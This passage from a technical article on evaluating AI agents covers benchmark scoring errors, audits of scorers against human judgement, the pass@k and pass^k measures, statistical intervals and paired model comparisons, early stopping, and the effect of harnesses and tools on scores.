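| τ²-bench, retail | Database comparison and checks on replies | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Judge model with a list of required facts | MiniMax M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Call matching and simulated state | MiniMax M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Judge model with a generated rubric | MiniMax M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
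| Total | | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

The two benchmarks that rely on programs were wrong on 16% of their tasks, and the two that rely on judges were wrong on 22%. But the error rates differ more within each pair than between the pairs, so the scorer's quality seems to matter more than its type.

BFCL's scoring errors came largely from comparing too much. The checker failed some runs because of a difference in punctuation, or because it compared a whole record when only a few fields mattered. The benchmark ended other runs before the agent could correct a mistake. In a set of 50 multi-turn tasks, the checker attributed 20 of the 25 failures to a mismatch in the final state, but only some of these were real failures, and the label doesn't show which.

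For every task, LiveMCPBench has a model write a new list of key points from the task's text, and a judge scores the run against that list. The same behaviour can pass under one list and fail under another, which contributes to the benchmark's large swings between repeated runs. Human experts wrote out the steps for each task, but the scorer uses these only if the model fails to produce a list.

In one of the two cases the paper works through, a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked for the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. It also made all five expected calls and left the database in the right state. The checker still failed the run because it searched the reply for "1628", a total that included flights the customer was cancelling. A more flexible text search wouldn't have helped,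 since the target was wrong. The paper lists this as a retail task although it is about flights, so the audit contains at least one labelling error.

In the other case, a customer asked to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a human without calling the return tool, and the run passed because the target database was the same as the starting one. The experts marked the run as a failure, but the unchanged target suggests that the task's author didn't expect a return, so the experts and the author may have disagreed about the right outcome.

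Scoring mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. In eight of the 11 disagreements on τ²-bench, the benchmark marked a success as a failure, and in the other three it marked a failure as a success. Kimi's overall score was therefore five tasks, or about 4.5 percentage points, too low. That is less than the 9.8% error rate suggests, but large enough to change the ranking of two models with similar scores.

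The audit tested one model per benchmark, so it can't show whether the errors favour some models over others. It covered all of LiveMCPBench but only small parts of BFCL and MCP-Atlas, so the error rates for those two might be different on other tasks.

A separate audit supports the general finding. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. The agent had succeeded in 10.7% of the runs, and the task was broken in another 4.7%. The error rate was 21.7% for WebArena, where the answer matching rejected acceptable replies, and zero for WorkArena, which checks specific fields in business records. But WorkArena contributed only 24 runs, and a checker that was wrong in one of every ten failure verdicts would still have an 8% chance of showing no errors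 in a sample that small.

### Put state checks before the judge

Vaghasiya and colleagues also built their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which combines state checks with a judge. After each turn, a set of programs checks facts about the environment, such as whether a file exists or a calendar contains the right event. If $g_j(s)$ is 1 when state $s$ passes check $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, the result is

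$$C_{\text{state}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} g_j(s)$$

A single failed check makes the product 0 and fails the run. If every check passes, a judge model may assess what the programs can't, such as whether the agent followed the policy and explained itself clearly, and the judge can still fail the run. If a tool call fails, the agent gets a limited chance to correct it, and the benchmark records successes on the first attempt separately from successes after a repair.

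In the refund task, the programs would check that the refund had been made and that nothing else had changed. The judge would then decide whether the agent had stated the amount and received a clear yes. If the agent wrote a fluent message about a refund that never happened, the run would fail before the judge saw it.

Six models each attempted 70 tasks, and Tool-Veritas agreed with the experts on 401 of the 420 runs, or 95.5%. That is much higher agreement than the four audited benchmarks had, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the tasks and most of the models were different and the researchers were evaluating their own product. The judge failed only two of the 348 runs that had passed the state checks, so the result is mainly evidence that well-written state checks work.

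All 19 disagreements were runs that Tool-Veritas failed and the experts passed. Avoiding false passes is a real strength, but the errors weren't spread evenly across the models:

| Model | Passed by Tool-Veritas | Passed by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 |
| GLM-5 | 62 | 64 |
| MiniMax M3 | 62 | 66 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61 | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 41 |

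Sonnet 4.6 beat GPT-4o mini by eight tasks according to Tool-Veritas, but by two according to the experts, who also had it tied with MiniMax M3. So even a scorer that agrees with experts 95.5% of the time can exaggerate the differences between models. An evaluator should check agreement separately for each model.

### Outcome or process?

Outcome scoring judges whether the agent reached the right result, and process scoring judges how it got there. The argument for outcome scoring is that users mostly care about the result, and there is often more than one good way to reach it. Many of the incorrect failing scores found in the audits came from requiring details that the user wouldn't have cared about.

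One reason to score the process is that a good outcome can hide luck, broken rules or expensive mistakes. Another is that a success rate doesn't explain why an agent fails. Dong and colleagues classified the 122 genuine failures in their sample and found that poor planning and failure to check results were more common than errors in carrying out actions. A developer who saw only the success rate might spend months making clicks more accurate instead of improving how the agent plans and checks its work.

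Much of this disagreement goes away once the evaluator separates the rules an agent must follow from the route it takes. Getting the customer's agreement is a rule the shop cares about even if the refund is correct, so breaking it should fail the run. Reading the payment record before the order record is part of the route and shouldn't affect the verdict.

Checking the delivery date is harder to score, because skipping it does harm only when the customer is past the limit. A required `get_shipment` call would catch the omission. The late-delivery version of the task would also catch it, without restricting how the agent finds the date. Outcome scoring over several versions of a task can therefore catch many of the mistakes that process scoring catches, with less risk of failing a good agent.

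A run should pass if the final state is right, the agent has broken no rules and any information it gave the user is correct. Programs should check as much of this as possible, and a judge should check the rest. Failed calls, needless lookups and partial progress are worth reporting in separate columns because they can help explain a result, but they shouldn't affect whether the run passes.

### Audit the scorer by hand

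Before trusting any scorer, an evaluator should compare it with human judgement. For an evaluation of moderate size, this takes a few days.

1. Test the tools. Call every tool that changes something and compare the database before and after. Then make a call that the tool should refuse, such as a refund on an order that doesn't exist. Bellibatlu and colleagues automated part of this, but when they planted defects, their checker missed most of them, so someone should also read the code.

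2. Test the scorer on runs with known verdicts. For the refund task, these should include a correct run, a correct run by a longer route, a run that does nothing, a $40 refund, a double refund, a refund without the customer's agreement and a false claim of success. If the scorer uses a judge with a reference, also give it the reference for a different task. A judge whose verdicts stay the same isn't using the reference properly.

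3. Draw a random sample of real runs, with a fixed number of passes and failures from each model and type of task. The audit by Dong and colleagues included only failures, so it couldn't detect undeserved passes. Fifty passes and fifty failures would take about 18 hours to review at the pace of Vaghasiya's experts. This is enough to find common faults but not to estimate their frequency precisely. Even with 150 runs, the 95% confidence interval around Dong's 15.3% ran from 10.4% to 22.0%.

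4. Have two people label each run independently, without seeing the scorer's verdict. They need the full trajectory and the state of the environment before and after. Dong and colleagues used four labels that also work well here: genuine failure, scorer error, broken task and unclear. Since these reviewers don't know the verdict, they can record success or failure first and identify scorer errors afterwards. A third person can settle disagreements.

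5. Measure agreement in a way that allows for chance. If 90% of runs succeed, a scorer that passes everything agrees with the reviewers 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The scorer that passes everything gets a kappa of 0, and a perfect scorer gets 1. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), people checked 140 records and agreed with the scorer on task success 89.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.777.

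6. Estimate the effect on each model's score. Let $p$ be the share of runs that the scorer passed, $a$ the share of reviewed passes that were wrong and $b$ the share of reviewed failures that were wrong. The corrected success rate is

$$p(1-a) + (1-p)\,b$$

If a scorer passed 60% of runs, and reviewers rejected 5% of the passes and overturned 15% of the failures, the corrected pass rate is 57% + 6% = 63%. If the correction is much larger for one model than another, the ranking isn't reliable.

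7. Fix the scorer, remove or repair the broken tasks, and rescore every saved run. Correcting only the runs that someone happened to review would favour the models with more runs in the sample. Then review a fresh sample, because a scorer adjusted to fit the first hundred runs will naturally look good on them.

Judge models can reduce the work. Dong and colleagues had two models from different companies label all 150 runs. People then reviewed the 74 runs on which the models disagreed and a random 30 on which they agreed. Checking some of the agreed runs is important because the judges in AgentJudgeBench often made the same mistakes, and two models that make the same mistakes will look reliable.

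## Repeat the runs and measure reliability

Even a scorer that passes this audit judges only one run at a time, and the next run of the same task can end differently. On an expense claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of professional work in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third. Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. An evaluator who ran each model once would have learned little about how well either handles the task.

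### Three measures of success

Suppose an agent attempts the refund task 20 times and succeeds 18 times. Its estimated pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 90%. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all $k$ succeed is pass^k. With $c$ successes in $n$ attempts, the standard estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

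where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts from $n$. There are 15,504 ways to choose five of the 20 attempts, and 8,568 of these contain only successes, so pass^5 is about 0.55. Any five attempts include at least three successes, because the agent failed only twice, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1. The same 20 runs therefore give 55%, 90% or 100%, depending on the measure. For a whole benchmark, the evaluator makes the estimate for each task and then averages over tasks.

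The right measure depends on how much harm a failed attempt does. pass@k suits work where someone can easily recognise a success and throw away the failures, such as code with a good set of tests. A shop should care more about pass^k, because a failed refund may already have sent money to the wrong person. pass^k is a demanding standard. An agent that succeeds half the time, the level that the evaluation group METR uses in its best-known measure, succeeds five times in a row only 3% of the time.

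### ThinkingBox: 20 attempts at 507 tasks

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had 18 models attempt each of 507 business tasks 20 times. The tasks are set in five fictional companies: an online shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer, a bank and a consulting firm. The agent talks to a simulated user, follows a written policy of roughly 900 to 3,700 words and changes records through MCP tools. The database resets before every attempt, and a check of the database state fails any run with a missing, wrong or extra change. For 30 of the tasks, a judge model also checks the final reply.

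| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 as reported | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 (47.5%) | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 (25.2%) | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 86.79% | 22.00% | 82 (16.2%) | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 88.56% | 25.36% | 102 (20.1%) | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 (45.6%) | 147 |
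| Kimi K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 (13.4%) | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 38 (7.5%) | 54 |

Li and colleagues calculate pass^20 by raising each task's success rate to the 20th power instead of using the standard estimate, so a task with 19 successes in 20 runs counts as 0.36 instead of 0. They chose this because the standard estimate can't distinguish between weak models that never achieve 20 successes, but their method overstates the reliability of inconsistent ones. Opus 5's reported figure exactly equals its strict share (the share of tasks that succeeded in all 20 runs), so it was probably calculated differently from the others. Comparing models by their strict shares is fairer.

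Opus 5's fall from 66.50% to 47.53% is far smaller than it would be if all the tasks were equally hard for the model. With a 66.5% chance on every task, Opus 5 would pass all 20 attempts on only $0.665^{20}$ of them, or about 0.03%, which would most likely be none of the 507. It actually passed all 20 attempts on 241 tasks and failed every attempt on 106. Its successes are concentrated in tasks that it nearly always completes.

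Kimi K3 passed nearly every task at least once but only 68 every time. It passed at least 75 of the 106 tasks that Opus 5 never passed, so most of those tasks are solvable. GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on pass@1 but second on pass^20.

Two agents with the same pass@1 should fail about equally often on the same thousand requests, whatever their pass^20, but one agent's failures may be more predictable than the other's. A company can test an agent like Opus 5 to find out which kinds of request fail and send those to a person, whereas a request that an agent like Kimi K3 completed in testing may well fail in use.

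*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures this predictability separately from success. If the agent's success rate on a task is $p$, its outcome consistency on that task is $1 - 4p(1-p)$, and a benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. A task contributes 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time. An agent that fails every task therefore scores 1, so this number is useful only alongside pass@1. ThinkingBox's published standard errors imply a consistency of roughly 0.85 for Opus 5 and 0.5 for Kimi K3. The paper also reruns tasks with reworded requests, reordered data fields or tool failures, and divides the new success rate by the original one. Across 15 models released over two years, its overall reliability score improved much less than accuracy did.

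Some of the inconsistency in ThinkingBox may come from the simulated user, whose wording varies between attempts. In an audit of 19,390 of the simulated user's replies, two judge models flagged 6.3% for inventing or contradicting something important. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of these flags. The flagged share was 1.7% in conversations with Opus 5 and 10.4% in those with GPT-5.4, so the problem may affect some models more than others.

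### How the failed runs end

Li and colleagues give each failed run one of four labels:

| Type of failure | What happened | Average share | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool usage | The agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or a failed lookup | 79.9% | 96.4% |
| Wrong state update | The agent changed something, but the final records were wrong | 10.3% | 2.0% |
| Incomplete user resolution | The agent left the request unfinished or gave a contradictory reply | 7.0% | 0.8% |
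| No state-changing action | The agent found the information but never made the required change | 2.9% | 0.8% |

In one tool-usage failure, a bank employee with read-only access to an application asked for permission to edit. The policy required a new access request, but the agent tried to grant the permission directly. It received an error because the employee already had access to the application, and it never recovered.

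The labels make tool errors look more important than they are, because a program applies them in a fixed order with tool usage first. If an agent fails to recover from a lookup error and later updates the wrong record, the run counts only as a tool-usage failure. Developers still have to read the runs to find out what caused the failures.

Failed runs usually look finished. In an analysis of 79,853 failures by 12 models, 81% ended normally after the agent had called a tool that changes something. In 67%, the last tool result also contained no explicit error. A programmatic check of the records found unintended extra changes in 43% of the failures. This weakens the case for pass@k in business work, because a user who can't recognise a failure doesn't know when to try again.

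### Why the same test gives different scores

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench's 95 tasks 23 times without changing the setup. The score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, or from 55 passes to 73, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. (The standard deviation measures how far a typical run falls from the mean.)

Chance alone could produce most of this variation. If every attempt had an independent 69.4% chance of success, the standard deviation would be

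$$\sqrt{\frac{0.694 \times 0.306}{95}} \approx 0.047$$

or 4.7 points. However, an agent's runs should normally vary less than this, because most agents find some tasks easy and others nearly impossible. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran the coding model Devstral 2 ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one harness, it averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, about half of what equal chances would give.

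LiveMCPBench's 5.4 points may exceed 4.7 only by chance, since 23 runs give a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The spread across reruns also combines variation in the agent's actions with variation in the scorer's criteria and verdicts. To isolate the scorer's contribution, an evaluator would have to score the same saved trajectories repeatedly, first with fixed criteria and then with newly written ones.

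The agent's own variation starts early. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs from 12 combinations of model, harness and settings, and found that two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one pair, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words) before one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

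A model's temperature controls how randomly it picks each token. Setting it to zero doesn't remove all variation between runs, because servers still introduce small differences in the arithmetic. It can also change what the test measures. At temperature zero, the average score of the model DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness. It is better to keep the temperature users will have and repeat the runs.

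### Put an interval around the score

Repeating the runs deals with only one kind of chance. The tasks themselves are a sample of all the tasks that the authors could have written, and another sample would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, accounts for both. Let $s_i$ be the success rate on task $i$ over all its attempts, $\bar s$ the average over $N$ tasks, and SE the standard error, the typical error in that average:

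$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}{N(N-1)}}, \qquad \text{95\% interval} = \bar s \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}$$

On ThinkingBox, Opus 5 has a standard error of 1.91 points and a reported interval of about 62.8% to 70.2%. GPT-5.4's score of 65.36% falls within that interval, so the two models are effectively tied on pass@1, although Opus 5 is far more consistent.

A common mistake is to treat every attempt as a separate task. Doing this with Opus 5's 10,140 attempts gives a standard error of 0.47 points, about a quarter of the correct figure. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this.

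The same problem occurs when tasks are variants of each other, like the versions of the refund task. An agent that misreads the policy will probably fail several of them at once. If each task has the same number of versions, the evaluator can average the results across each task's versions and treat each average as one observation. In one reading test that Miller analysed, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by ignoring such groups.

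A confidence interval accounts only for random variation. If a scoring rule fails the same correct answer every time, it shifts the whole interval, and adding more runs won't correct the error.

### Compare two models on the same tasks

Suppose models A and B each attempt the same 100 tasks once. Both pass 50, A alone passes 14, B alone passes 4, and neither passes the other 32. A scores 64% and B scores 54%.

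If the evaluator treats the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 6.9 points and the 95% interval is −3.6 to 23.6 points, which includes zero, so A's lead could be luck. A paired comparison uses the difference on each task, which is 1 for the 14 tasks, −1 for the 4 and 0 for the rest. When these differences replace $s_i$ in the formula above, the standard error drops to 4.1 points and the interval becomes about 1.9 to 18.1, so the evaluator can be fairly confident from the same runs that A is better. Pairing reduces the standard error because both models succeed or fail together on many tasks.

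In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates how large an accuracy gap is needed for a convincing comparison on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. At around 50% accuracy, the gap must be about 11 points for an unpaired comparison of single runs, 8 points with pairing alone, and between 2 and 4 points with pairing and averages over many runs.

Pairing requires results for each task, which many leaderboards don't publish. Without them, Wang's rule of thumb is that when each model has one run, the standard error of the paired difference is usually close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, where $p$ is one model's success rate and $N$ is the number of tasks. For Toolathlon's 108 tasks at a success rate of around 60%, this is 4.7 points, so a gap would have to exceed about 9 points to be statistically significant. Claude Fable 5's lead of 1.8 points over Opus 4.8 on that benchmark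 would be too small to distinguish from noise if each score came from a single run.

Comparing more models increases the chance of a false finding. Eighteen models make 153 pairs, and if all 18 were equally good, tests at the usual 5% level would still show a difference in seven or eight pairs on average. *evalci* adjusts for the number of comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to a single test of whether any of the models differ.

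### Decide how many runs to buy

The number of runs needed depends on whether the evaluator cares about the exact set of tasks or about the skill it represents. For a fixed set, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine full runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36, assuming a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. These figures suit a developer who wants to know whether a change to the harness helped on one benchmark, but they don't show whether the improvement would hold on new tasks.

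For conclusions about the skill, Miller gives the number of tasks needed:

$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of attempts per task for each model. $\omega^2$ is how much the true gap between the models varies from task to task, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are how much each model's results vary between attempts at the same task. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists.

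More attempts per task shrink only the last two terms. In Miller's example with 198 tasks, going from one attempt per task to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5, and unlimited attempts would only reduce it to about 6.6. Making one attempt on each of 1,980 different tasks, which is the same total number of attempts, would reduce it to about 4.2. New tasks are therefore more useful than repeated attempts for comparing models, as long as writing the tasks doesn't cost too much.

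Repeating runs reduces the standard error even less when the agent is consistent. With one attempt per task, Opus 5's standard error on ThinkingBox would have been about 2.1 points, so the other 19 attempts reduced it by only 0.2 points. But they were useful for identifying which tasks the model can do every time.

Proving that an agent is reliable takes many runs. Even an agent that passes a task 20 times out of 20 could plausibly have a true success rate as low as 86%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 99%, the evaluator needs about 300 successes in a row. Running that many trials is worthwhile only for a few tasks where failure would do serious damage.

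A sensible plan is to start with about five attempts per task and use them to estimate the terms in the formula. The evaluator can then add more tasks to compare models, or more attempts per task to measure pass^k for a larger $k$. The evaluator should fix the final number of tasks and attempts before looking at which model is ahead, because stopping as soon as the preferred model leads makes a false finding much more likely.

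### Stop some runs early

Another way to save money is to end a run once its result seems clear. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained two small classifiers on past runs of a benchmark, one to predict success and one to predict failure. After each step, the classifiers estimate how the run will end, using signs such as repeated actions, error messages and the time since the last edit. If either classifier's confidence is high enough, the harness stops the run and records the prediction as the result.

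Shi and colleagues tested this on 7,116 Toolathlon runs by 22 models, and the classifiers always predicted the results of a model they had not seen. With a confidence threshold of 90%, early stopping removed 23% of the steps and 44% of the text that the models had to read. The models' scores changed by 0.9 points on average, and their ranking stayed almost the same. On SWE-bench Verified, where one full run of a leading model costs several hundred dollars, a 95% threshold removed 26% of the steps and changed scores by 1.1 points.

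The method may penalize agents for making errors even when they would recover, though recovering from errors is exactly the skill under test. On Toolathlon, the success classifier was never confident enough to stop a run at the 90% threshold, so every early stop counted as a failure. About 3% of the stopped runs would have succeeded. A classifier that learned from weaker agents may predict failure after several errors, even if a stronger agent would find a way around them. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.9 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 2.2, both more than the average loss.

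Early stopping is also a poor fit for pass^k, because a single wrong verdict makes a perfect record count as a failure. If the classifier wrongly stopped 1% of an otherwise perfect agent's attempts, about 18% of its 20-attempt records would contain a false failure. Shi and colleagues recommend early stopping for repeated tests during development, and full runs for any published score. The method also needs past runs on the same benchmark, so it can't help with the first evaluation on a new set of private tasks.

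## Separate the model's skill from everything else in the score

Repeating the runs shows how much of a score is chance, but not how much comes from the model. On SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness for programming. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) compares this 9.5-point gap with the gains of 2 to 4 points that papers often present as real progress between models.

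Whoever builds a harness decides what text the model sees, how the software reads its calls, whether to retry a failed one, when to summarise a long history and when to stop. Every score therefore belongs to a model, a harness, a set of tools and a budget together, where the budget is the limit on text, time or money. (Many researchers call the harness a scaffold.)

### Vary one part at a time

The obvious experiment is to change one part of the setup and keep the rest the same. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) changed only the setting that selects the agent's prompting method, using 15 of τ-bench's retail tasks. GPT-4o's score moved by as much as four tasks out of 15. However, the noise in a single run was about two tasks, and the difference between the best and worst methods wasn't statistically significant for any single model. Measuring the effect of a harness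 takes as many tasks as comparing two models.

Testing one model in two harnesses also can't show whether another model would react in the same way. Suppose two models attempt a set of refund tasks in two harnesses, with these invented results:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Model B | 50% | 64% | 57% |
| Average | 55% | 57% | 56% |

An evaluator who used only the first harness would report that A leads by 10 points, and one who used only the second would report that B leads by 14. *MedicalHarness* (2026) gives a way to measure this. It splits the variation in scores, $SS_T$, into parts for the model, the harness ($SS_H$), the interaction between them ($SS_{MH}$) and repeated runs. The harness share is

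$$\frac{SS_H + SS_{MH}}{SS_T}$$

Each part is a sum of squared differences over the cells of the table. In the example, each model's average is 1 point from the overall average, which contributes $4 \times 1^2 = 4$. The harnesses also contribute 4. The total is 152, so the interaction accounts for the remaining 144. The harness share includes the interaction, so it is (4 + 144)/152, or 97%. A real test would need several runs per cell to separate the interaction from chance.

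Real results are less extreme. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analysed 166 benchmark runs by coding agents. Its most trustworthy estimate comes from a subset of ten models and ten harnesses, where each model ran in at least two harnesses and each harness ran at least two models. In that subset, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the harness for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%, though the harness's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Pairings still mattered in individual cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in one company's harness, but GPT-4o scored only 26% in that harness, compared with 38% to 39% in two others.

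The effect also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured the agreement between rankings of the same models in different harnesses, with 1 meaning full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, but only 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, where they navigate websites. The second estimate is very rough, with an interval from almost 0 to 0.58. An evaluator who wants to rank models should test all of them in at least two or three harnesses and report whether the order changes.

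### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, science, web navigation and customer service. The project took 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000. Running hundreds of virtual machines in parallel cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours.

Kapoor and colleagues ran four of the models at two levels of reasoning effort. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher level produced equal or lower accuracy. In their abstract, they call this a reduction in the majority of runs, which is slightly too strong because the 21 include ties. Still, evaluators can't assume that the highest setting is the best one. More recently, Claude Fable 5.2 also scored lower at maximum effort on FrontierCode 2.0. The result from Kapoor and colleagues doesn't show that long reasoning is useless, because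 the high setting for the Claude models was only 4,096 tokens.

An agent's score also depends on the computing budget for the whole run. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats capability as a curve of an agent's score against its computing budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound on the agent's capability. Running a sample of tasks at three or four budgets is usually enough to see whether the curve has levelled off.

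The leaderboard also compared harnesses. On two benchmarks, harnesses built for the task beat a general-purpose one in 20 of 24 comparisons, although the general one was usually cheaper. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. Kapoor and colleagues highlight a ninefold difference in cost on this benchmark, between $171 for GPT-5 in SeeAct and $1,577 for Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use, with accuracy only two points apart. But both the model and the harness differ in this comparison, so we can't tell which caused the extra cost.

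CORE-Bench Hard shows how misleading results from a single harness can be. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.1% in the benchmark's original harness, for $412. According to the website of Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard, Opus 4.5 later scored 77.8% in Claude Code, for $87, which was drastically better than it did in the original harness. Its Claude Code score rose to 95.5% after people corrected the grading by hand, and the team declared the benchmark solved. A forecaster who looked only at results from the original harness would have concluded that models were still far from solving it.

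### Test with the full set of tools

Companies keep adding tools to their products, but benchmarks often give an agent only the tools its tasks need. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) studied how an agent's performance on tasks it can already do changes as its harness grows. The researchers took 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks and released the tools in stages, starting with the most widely needed. The agent first attempted each task at the earliest stage that had everything the task required, then again at later stages, with more tools to choose from. The researchers did the same with skills, which are written procedures that an agent can look up, and with helper agents, to which a lead agent delegates work. The study used 520 tools, 42 skills and 62 helpers in total.

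Agents started to fail tasks they had solved before. In the worst cases, the relative drop in success on earlier tasks was 5.3% as tools were added, 4.0% with more skills and 34.7% with more helpers. The paper's opening figure gives larger drops of 12.1%, 13.8% and 46.4%, so these sizes are only approximate. The drop for helpers is also based on very few successes, because it occurred on 63 hard tasks, of which the agent passed only about three even when it had just the helpers each task needed.

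On the larger group of 454 tasks, though, GPT-5's pass rate rose from 26.0% with only the tools listed as necessary to 30.2% with the full catalogue. The extra tools were probably useful for checks and alternative routes that the lists left out. With the full catalogue, the agent also used nearly three times as many tokens. Because performance can fall on some old tasks while the average rises, an evaluator should record which tasks changed as well as the overall pass rate.

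Adding more skills had almost no effect on the pass rate, but the GPT-5 agents used almost none of the skills they were given. A newer model, GPT-5.5, used 82% of them when it was given only the relevant ones. An extra component can look harmless because the agent ignores it, and evaluators can check for this in the trajectories.

When an agent with helpers failed a task that it had solved earlier, it had usually stopped calling a helper it needed. It was rarely distracted by a new, irrelevant one. A test that counts only wrong choices would miss these omissions. The evaluator should run each task once with the minimum set of tools and once with the full set, and compare which required tools the agent calls in each run.

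### Measure efficiency with a shared harness

Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in how much work they do. *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TAE-Bench to measure this difference. The benchmark has 191 tasks with documents, spreadsheets, images and audio. All 27 models work in the same harness with the same 27 tools.

People solved each task independently and pooled the facts and intermediate results that a solver might need. A call is effective if it is the first to obtain one of these, or if a later effective call depends on its output. If an agent makes $T$ calls and $U$ of them are effective, its effective interaction rate is $U/T$. Suppose an agent in the refund task makes the five necessary calls, checks the delivery date and reads the same order a second time. It makes seven calls, six of them effective, so its rate is 6/7, or 86%.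 The date check counts as effective even though some successful runs skip it.

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro each solved 28 of the 43 harder tasks, which require the agent to work out a strategy. Astra averaged 26 calls and 0.9 million tokens per task, while Kimi averaged 62 calls and 4.9 million tokens. Astra's effective rate was 52% and Kimi's was 34%.

An agent can make more tool calls and still process less text. On the 148 routine tasks, GPT-6.1 Terra averaged 18.6 calls to Astra's 14.7 but used about a third fewer tokens. The harness resends the history for every new reply, and Terra put roughly two calls in each one. In one audit of 32 receipts, Terra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both got the right answer, but Terra made 50 calls in nine rounds and DeepSeek made 85 calls in 58 rounds.

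The effective rate covers only successful runs, so a weak model's rate comes mostly from easier tasks. Comparing two models only on tasks that both solved fixes this. On 158 such tasks, Astra averaged 15.2 calls and Terra 18.9. The rate can also miss useful calls, because the list of useful facts can be incomplete. In one geometry task, Kimi K3.1 Pro found the answer by building candidate shapes and comparing them with the image. Only 8 of its 35 calls counted as effective, although the approach was good.

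Liu and colleagues argue that because every model uses the same harness, the remaining differences come from the models. This holds within that harness, but because of the interactions described above, the harness may suit some models better than others. *The Open Agent Leaderboard* instead tests five models in each of five harnesses and plots quality against cost for each combination.

Buyers may find it useful to compare models by cost per solved task, which is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. On TAE-Bench's harder tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 used 3.2 million tokens per attempt and solved 25.6% of tasks, while the larger Claude Opus 5.5 used 2.5 million and solved 60.5%. Haiku therefore used about 12.5 million tokens per solved task and Opus about 4 million, a difference that Haiku's lower price per token might not offset. Prices also change quickly (OpenAI cut o3's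 by 80%), so a report should give token counts as well as dollar costs, and say when the prices were recorded.

### Decide which performance to elicit

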